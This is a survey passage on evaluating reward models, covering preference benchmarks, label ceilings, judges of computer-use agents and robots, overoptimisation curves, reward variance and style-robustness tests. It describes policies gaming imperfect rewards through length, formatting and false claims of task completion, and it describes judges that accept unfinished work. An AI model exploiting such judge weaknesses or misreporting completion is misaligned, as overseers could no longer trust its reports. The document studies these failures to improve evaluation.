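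The Ties subset covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9, "green" 4 and "brown" 3. It meets the first criterion but fails the second, and a policy trained on it would have a much stronger incentive to choose "red" over "green" than "green" over "brown". Ties is the only subset in which the size of the score differences matters.

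### Human votes and checkable answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues published in 2024, uses two kinds of labels. As Malik and colleagues describe it, one part consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The other part uses correct and incorrect answers to five existing tests of graduate-level science, instruction following, mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

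A human vote reflects whatever the voter cared about, including tone and layout, and the voter may not notice a mistake. A checkable answer has a definite label, but most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a kind letter or a good plot, has no correct answer to check against. Malik and colleagues left votes out of RewardBench 2 because they didn't want to prescribe subjective preferences. Their labels are cleaner as a result, but the benchmark omits much of what people need a learned reward for.

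Reward models that do well on one kind of label don't always do well on the other. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks and report that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.97 with RewardBench, 0.95 with PPE's checkable answers and 0.89 with its human votes. These figures are somewhat misleading because three of the 17 models were deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and most of those three did terribly on every benchmark. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the paper's scores is still 0.90 with RewardBench, but only 0.46 with human votes.

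The remaining 14 models also scored similarly on the votes, from 59.5% to 63.5%, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 73. They may really be about equally good at predicting votes, but noisy labels would also make their scores more similar.

### How the labels limit the score

Disagreement among people limits how accurately a reward model can match their labels. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. We can use this rate to roughly estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach.

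Suppose that in every pair, a randomly chosen person prefers the more popular answer with probability q. Two people agree if both choose it or neither does, so their agreement rate is

a = q² + (1 − q)².

Suppose two people prefer the same answer 63% of the time, and the share of people who prefer the more popular answer is the same for every comparison. That share is then about 75.5%. A perfect reward model would always score the more popular answer higher, so it would match a single person's label about 75.5% of the time.

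This assumes that all pairs are equally controversial. At the other extreme, people might agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. An agreement rate of 63% would then mean that people agree on 26% of pairs and split evenly on 74%, and a perfect reward model would score 26% + 37% = 63%. The ceiling is therefore between 63% and 76%. With an agreement rate of 77%, the highest that Casper and colleagues cite, the ceiling is between 77% and 87%.

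A score of 65% can thus be poor or close to perfect, depending on the labels. A score well above the ceiling would suggest that the reward model had already seen the labels. Taking the majority view of several people for each pair raises the ceiling but hides how divided they were, since a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model should represent such disagreement, and theirs outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether that range is right.

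Definite labels can also be wrong. For the Factuality subset, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers as accurate or inaccurate, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four answers in each case. They discarded the roughly 30% of cases in which the two models disagreed. This removes many errors, and probably some of the hardest cases, but it keeps the errors that both models make. A reward model that ranks the answers correctly in one of those cases is marked wrong.

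The results give reason to be cautious about such labels. When Malik and colleagues later ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge on the finished benchmark, it scored only 73.3% on Factuality, even though each case had been kept only if the model agreed. Its judgments apparently depended a good deal on how the question was asked.

Labeling errors matter most when scores are high. In Focus, the researchers checked the method that produced the answers but did not check every case, and the best model scored 98.4%. If 2% of the labels are wrong, that model may have no room left to improve.

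Contamination, by contrast, makes scores too high. Pan and colleagues name it as a weakness of existing benchmarks. If a language model was trained on a test's answers, a reward model built on it may rate those answers correctly without being able to rate new ones. The part of PPE with checkable answers carries this risk because it uses published tests. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 widely used tests and made sure there was no overlap. Such a check protects a benchmark only until its own data become public.

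Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without seeing its answers, by repeatedly choosing whichever version of their model scores best. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own. They think this may be a sign that other developers tuned their models to the first version in this way.

### Computer-use agents

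Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation gets more expensive as outputs get longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors in work near expert level. An agent that operates a computer may click and type for a hundred steps, and someone must then judge whether it did what the user asked. Developers increasingly give this job to *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input.

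Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such judges in *OSReward*. They had agents from four model families carry out tasks on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. After they discarded runs spoiled by technical faults, 1,128 recordings remained. Three annotators independently labelled each one as a success or a failure, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers discussed the rest and threw out 109 recordings with other problems. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures, and the labelling took about 800 hours.

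A success label avoids the problem of the per-prompt constant because "success" is meant to be the same standard for every task, but it requires a rule for borderline cases. Sun and colleagues counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had guessed or recalled it instead of finding it on the computer.

They also selected 284 difficult runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Each judge received the task, the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots.

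| Judge | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Accuracy, hard runs (%) | Hard successes accepted (%) | Hard failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Always answers "failure" | 56.8 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 |

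Accuracy alone is a poor guide here. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would be as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues therefore also report the average of the last two columns, which is 50% for any judge that always gives the same verdict.

They conclude that even the best judges fall short of an ideal one, but people do too. Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of the runs. By the same calculation as before, a single annotator would match the prevailing verdict between 83% and 91% of the time, so the best judge was about as accurate as one trained person. The comparison is rough because the reviewers removed some runs after measuring agreement.

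The larger concern is that the judges tend to make the same mistake, which is accepting an unfinished task. This accounted for about two thirds of their errors, and they accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. A policy trained on such a reward would learn that it can stop early and claim to have finished.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. But removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the useful text is a record of what the agent did. The experiment doesn't show how often a false claim of success misled a judge.

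A majority vote of the best three judges gained only about one point over the best single judge, because the three tended to misjudge the same runs. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs. Sun and colleagues find this informative, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pool of two judges would reach 100% if one always output "success" and the other always output "failure".

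Even careful human labels contained errors. When the senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set, they found that 18 labels, nearly 5%, were wrong. The error rate in the full set is probably lower, because these runs were unusually difficult. But the top three judges on the full set are only 0.2 points apart, so a few label errors could change their order.

### Robots

Researchers have often tested reward models for robots by checking whether the score rises during a successful demonstration. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that any score that simply rises with time will pass this test.

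The benchmark RRM-Bench-1K has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot completed part of the task, failed or undid its earlier work. A program turned these marks into a reference score over time. The score fell at least once in more than half of the attempts.

The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which a robot can appear to be doing well when it isn't, or when nobody could tell:

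- The robot makes the right movements without the right effect, such as wiping a table while the stain remains.
- It handles an object competently but puts it in the wrong place, or does the steps in the wrong order.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera doesn't show the part of the scene that matters.

As in a preference benchmark, the labels show which of two attempts should score higher, not what either score should be. Liang and colleagues compare final scores only between attempts at the same task, so an evaluator doesn't need to score all tasks on the same scale.

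Researchers tested 27 evaluators, some designed for robots and others general-purpose models. Final scores were fairly reliable. For three evaluators, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete in at least three quarters of the tasks. Random choice picked the most complete attempt in fewer than half. But for three other evaluators, at least half of the failed attempts in the first two situations scored as high as a typical success.

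Scores during an attempt were much worse. Liang and colleagues checked, second by second, whether each evaluator's score rose or fell when the reference did. Their results imply that about 90% of the changes in the reference were rises, so a program that ignored the video and always answered "rising" would be about 90% accurate. None of the 27 evaluators did as well. The closest, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 86.5% accurate when it compared two frames at a time. It detected 36% of the falls, and about a third of the falls it reported were real.

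Plain accuracy penalizes evaluators that try to detect rare setbacks, because they will raise some false alarms. Liang and colleagues mainly use a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight. On that measure, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 0.63 and the program that always answers "rising" scores about 0.47, but several evaluators built specifically for robots score lower than the program.

In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over. Of the nine evaluators whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, five lowered their score at that point, and two ended with a higher score than before the accident. Across the benchmark, general-purpose models detected dropped objects much more often than objects in the wrong place. This is probably because a drop looks like a setback, while an object placed neatly in the wrong spot looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instructions.

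Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every evaluator less accurate. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. As Liang and colleagues ran them, none of the 27 evaluators could report that the footage showed too little to judge.

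## Does a high test score predict good results once the reward is optimised?

A reward model can do well on a test set and still fail when a system searches for high-scoring answers (see the second section). How badly it fails depends on how hard the system searches and what kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are worthless, and a reward model scores them above all the others but ranks every other pair correctly. About 2% of random pairs include a worthless answer, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

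Now we use it for *best-of-n*, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If any of the n answers is worthless, the reward model will pick it. To see what this does to quality, let the worthless answers have a true value of 0, and let the others take every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The average true value of the chosen answer is then

0.99ⁿ × n / (n + 1),

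where 0.99ⁿ is the chance that none of the answers is worthless, and n / (n + 1) is the average value of the best of n good ones.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping a worthless one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

Another reward model with the same accuracy could do far better. Suppose it correctly sorts answers into 25 equal grades of quality but ranks them at random within each grade. One pair in 25 falls within a single grade, and the model gets half of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is also 98%. With best-of-100, the answers it selects have an average true value of about 0.98. Accuracy can't distinguish the two reward models because it counts every mistake equally, wherever it falls in the range of quality.

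### Overoptimisation and its curves

The true value in the table rises and then falls, although the score of the chosen answer keeps climbing. This is overoptimisation.

Measuring this requires a stand-in for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model, which can label as many answers as needed, in place of people. The gold model supplied the preference labels for training other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

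They also needed a scale for how hard a policy had been pushed, and used the *KL divergence* between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π.

The KL divergence between the new policy and the original is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and about 2.3 if the new policy makes each of its answers ten times as likely as before. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for 4 answers and 3.6 for 100. It grows so slowly with n that reaching a KL of 20 would take more than a billion answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since training can keep changing the policy.

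For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve for the gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. The curve starts at zero, so R is the gain over the initial policy. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone by the time d is e (about 2.7) times as large. In terms of KL, that is a factor of about 7.4. If the gold reward peaks at a KL of 10, a policy that continues to 74 will be back where it started.

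Gao and colleagues found that both improvement and overoptimisation required a higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty proportional to the KL from the reward. In their experiments, this penalty let policies reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that KL.

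The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, for instance, the experiment won't detect the damage from optimising for length, so the real problem could be worse than these curves show.

Some later training methods, called direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. These methods can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, favoured the trained policy's answers as KL increased. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

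### Accuracy and regret in ninety pairs of reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts where a policy will end up on such a curve. A reliable prediction would remove the need to train the policy to find out. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold one and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

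For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, counting the answer that the gold model scored higher as the correct one. They then optimised one policy on the proxy and another on the gold model, and divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's. If the gains were 1.5 and 2 points, the proxy's result was 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A correlation of 0.75 would be quite useful to somebody choosing between reward models, though Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The larger worry is that their set-up probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be in practice, because their reward models differed mainly in how much random noise was in their labels, whereas two real reward models may have learned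 entirely different systematic errors. Even in this set-up, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply in a simple case, where the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected true reward of an answer is then a fixed fraction k of its score. They calculated the relationship between k and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

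k = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy)).

At 75% accuracy, k is 0.5, so half of any apparent gain is real. At 90% it is 0.90, and at 98% it is 0.996. Such noise wastes some optimisation effort, but it never makes a policy worse on average, because a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. The first reward model in this section is also 98% accurate, yet most of its choices at best-of-100 are bad. Its errors all fall on the same kind of answer and all raise the score, so they aren't independent noise.

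In the experiments with one gold model, the gold reward hardly dropped as n increased, whichever proxy selected the answers. With another gold model, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. A tester who knew only the accuracies couldn't have predicted which would happen.

The test comparisons that best predicted the outcome were between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between the best and middling answers for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy ends up choosing among answers that are already good. This is another reason to be suspicious of benchmarks whose rejected answers are obviously bad.

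The correlation also depended on the subject of the prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated with those results at only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues think the different kinds of prompts may influence one another during training.

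Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 on most measures. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons, and when Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### RewardBench 2 before and after training

Malik and colleagues ran similar experiments with RewardBench 2, using standard tests of language models instead of a gold reward. For best-of-n, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer to each question. The average score of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

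This is a strong result, though the choice of language model helped. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models and tested it on nine tasks. Its average across those tasks before PPO was 54.1. The two right-hand columns in the table use different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable.

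| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different language model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models came from the same family of language models as the policy, and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. Their benchmark scores spanned nearly 19 points, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5 on RewardBench 2.

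The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores came from a different branch of the Llama family. They were the best at choosing from 16 answers but among the worst for PPO. The one with the highest score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues still found the gap when they changed the strength of the KL penalty.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. Frick and colleagues, who built PPE, also examined how reward models performed in RLHF training. The correlations below are calculated from Malik and colleagues' published scores for the same 17 reward models, excluding the three trained on reversed preferences.

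| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

The negative correlations mostly come from the five mismatched reward models, which had high benchmark scores and poor results, so they don't mean that a good score is harmful. Among the nine matched models, the correlations with the PPO result were between −0.44 and 0.12, but the results were so similar that there was little to predict.

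Surprisingly, scores on PPE's human votes tracked the best-of-16 results more closely than RewardBench 2 scores did, even though the 14 reward models differed only slightly on the votes. Fourteen models are too few to conclude that votes are generally the better predictor.

The PPO results may also make the reward models look more alike than they are. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so they would have recorded a policy that improved and then collapsed at its peak. This is a reasonable way to find out what a reward model can achieve, but it hides overoptimisation. A developer without a reliable test of the policy wouldn't know when to stop training.

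Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to train their own reward model rather than reuse a high-scoring one. They recommend following the high-scoring model's training method, but starting from the language model the developers intend to improve.

### A high correlation that depends on first place

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, say that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. In each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs of answers, both are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's needs. To test the claim, they ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by results with best-of-16 and PPO on a small language model. A larger language model, given each user's criteria, judged the results.

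The two measures below give very different impressions. *Spearman correlation* compares the whole ranking, while *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more weight to the top.

| | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |

NDCG is high because of how Ma and colleagues calculated it. The best of the six reward models counts for 63 points, and the others count for 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, in order of quality. Each model's points shrink the further down the predicted list it appears. The benchmark put the best model first, and any list that does so has an NDCG of at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random list would put the best model first one time in six.

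The rest of the benchmark ranking predicted the results poorly. The reward model that came last on the benchmark, with an accuracy of about 54%, came second with both best-of-16 and PPO. A random ordering of six reward models would give a Spearman correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty in the correlation that comes from comparing only six reward models.

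The two older personalised benchmarks in the comparison did worse, with Spearman correlations from 0.03 to 0.14, so the new benchmark may well be an improvement. But "faithful predictor" is much too strong a description on this evidence.

In their raw results, all six reward models improved the answers with best-of-16. But with PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, two of the six produced policies that scored below the untrained language model. One of those two had an accuracy of about 67%, only four points behind the reward model that came first.

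### How a perfectly accurate reward can train slowly

Overoptimisation explains how an inaccurate reward can ruin a policy. It doesn't explain why a very accurate one might barely improve it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model must also separate the answers that the policy actually writes. They measure this with *reward variance*. For a prompt x, a policy π and a reward model r, it is

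Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²],

where y is an answer drawn from π and r̄ is the average reward of such answers. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random answers. Accuracy ignores the size of such differences, so it says nothing about reward variance.

A policy might write a good answer about half the time, a bad one about half the time and, very rarely, gibberish. One reward model scores these 0.501, 0.500 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both rank all three correctly, but the variance of the reward, ignoring the gibberish, is 0.00000025 under the first model and 0.25 under the second.

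Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely to the extent that its reward is above average. In this example, the initial push towards the good answer is proportional to

½ × ½ × (reward of good answer − reward of bad answer),

so it is 1,000 times weaker with the first reward model. Training moves in the right direction, but it hardly moves.

Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 isn't an easy fix, because the gibberish would then have a reward of −1,000, and the update would change sharply whenever the policy happened to write it. More generally, developers estimate each update from a limited number of sampled answers, and scaling up the rewards scales up the error in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

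Their first theorem puts a lower limit on training time. If V is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by any fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The limit applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the push can't start small and then grow quickly. It can't because the quantities that govern how fast the push changes are also small when the variance is low.

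The second theorem compares a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives a very high reward to a single good answer that the policy already writes fairly often. A third theorem shows that one reward model can be better than another for some initial policies and worse for others, because the variance depends on which answers a policy tends to write.

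Razin and colleagues proved these last two results for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. All three theorems also assume that the gradient is calculated exactly. Real training meets neither condition, so the researchers also ran experiments.

One experiment used a public reward model as the gold reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other language models. A sixth kept the gold reward's ranking of answers but had smaller gaps between their scores. The researchers put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing their variances.

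| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

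The gold reward with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward, and accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. These numbers exaggerate the contrast between the two measures. They appear to cover only the five learned rewards and the altered gold reward, which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five learned rewards, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers ranked the models identically, so either would have predicted the results equally well.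 The experiment proves that an accurate reward can train slowly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have this problem.

The learned rewards also suggest that the answers used in a benchmark can make its results misleading. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' answers did best on other models' answers and worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues got no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, but this may be because all their reward models learned from the same collection of answers, with different amounts of noise. A reward model that was bad on one source of answers was therefore probably bad on all of them.

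In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies on four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best gold reward. High variance is therefore not enough by itself, since a reward model that gave random scores would also have high variance.

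Low reward variance might explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models chose well among 16 answers but gave poor results when used for training. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for best-of-n. But Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance, and overoptimisation could also explain their results.

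### What a developer can use a benchmark score for

Benchmark scores are good for ruling out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on reversed preferences. These models had by far the lowest scores on RewardBench 2 and were also poor at choosing answers. Only one of them noticeably improved the policy with PPO.

A high test score is also a reasonable sign that a reward model can choose well among a few answers to prompts like those in the test. The same is probably true when the model picks the best of several answers to each prompt to build training data, since the task is the same.

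Checking the chosen answers directly makes more sense as n grows. Someone who ran 20 rounds of best-of-100 with the reward model described at the start of this section and read the 20 chosen answers would find about 13 of them worthless.

For reinforcement learning, a developer can use the score to set a minimum standard, but the highest-scoring reward model may not produce the best policy. A better way to choose is to compare a few models that meet the standard on a sample of answers from the policy that will be trained. Measuring reward variance on these answers requires no human labels, but measuring accuracy requires some. Neither measurement shows when to stop training, so people also have to judge new answers as the policy changes, including those the reward model scores highest.

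## Does the reward model score answers for the right reasons?

A reward model can rank answers correctly without measuring their quality. If the better answers in its training data were usually longer, it may have learned to reward length. Such a model will pass any test in which the better answers are also longer, but a policy optimised against it can raise its score by making answers longer without making them better.

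Researchers have two ways to check whether a reward model scores answers for the right reasons. They can change the style or wording of the answers and see whether the ranking changes, which works for any reward model. If the reward model writes an explanation before its verdict, they can also check the explanation.

### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three one-sentence descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box. The correct sentence, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct sentence.

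The RM-Bench benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which language model wrote each answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the "easy" comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in the "hard" ones.

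| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average in 2024 but did slightly worse than chance on the hard comparisons. It could still detect many errors, since it chose the right answer about 75% of the time when the styles matched, but it gave an elaborate style about as much weight as correctness. In mathematics and code, its hard accuracy was only 28.4% and 30.7%, so it usually chose the wrong answer with the more elaborate style.

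The last two models in the table have almost the same average, but the difference between each model's easy and hard accuracy shows that they have opposite biases. One favours elaborate answers and the other favours short ones, so policies trained on them would probably go wrong in different ways.

Average scores have risen a lot since 2024, to 87.1% for one of the 2026 models described below. Liu and colleagues also claim that their benchmark correlates strongly with how well policies perform after training. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but this is weak evidence because they used only four reward models.

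### Changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the original RewardBench with 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding "and true is true" five times. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition errors. The rest target particular subjects, including one that adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

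The researchers compare rankings instead of raw scores because stray quotation marks may reasonably lower an answer's score. If both answers have them, their ranking should stay the same.

One transformation exploits a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the right solution always puts the final result in a box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". For example, one question asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle with diameter AB, where angle A is 14°. The right solution boxes 76°, and the wrong one gives 90° under the heading. Swapping the two formats leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it can reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Much of that model's original score therefore came from recognising the format.

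Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top models on RewardBench and found substantial drops across model types and sizes, sometimes to below 50%. They also trained their own reward models. The table compares one trained in the standard way with one also trained to give paraphrases similar scores.

| Category | Standard, original text (%) | Standard, transformed (%) | Paraphrase-trained, original text (%) | Paraphrase-trained, transformed (%) |
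|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The extra training on paraphrases made every drop in accuracy smaller, even for transformations the model had never seen. Part of this improvement reflects the paraphrase-trained model's lower starting accuracy, and it did worse than the standard model on transformed safety questions. Still, when the researchers used each model to improve a language model, the paraphrase-trained one led to better answers in up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the benchmark to compare other training methods.

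A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a reward model scored answers for the wrong reasons. One transformation shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, and a reward model that fails this test may be unable to read the question. The format swap is better evidence because it changes a single cue and shows that the ranking depended on it. Neither benchmark can detect reliance on a cue that its designers didn't think to change.

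### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

A reward model that writes out its reasons might reveal cues that nobody thought to test. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called *rationale consistency*, roughly the share of people's reasons that the model also gives.

1. Start with comparisons that human experts have explained. GPT-5 splits the explanations for each comparison into separate, specific points, and the researchers keep the comparisons with three to seven points.
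2. Ask the model under test for five reasons, in order of importance, followed by its verdict.
3. Have another language model score how well each human point matches each of the five reasons, from 0 to 1. A vague reason that doesn't locate the problem gets 0.
4. Pair human points with the model's reasons, using each at most once, so that the total score S is as high as possible.
5. Divide S by the number of human points, H, and average over all N comparisons:

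RC = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

The rule in step 4 prevents a broad reason, such as "B follows the instructions better", from getting credit for several human points.

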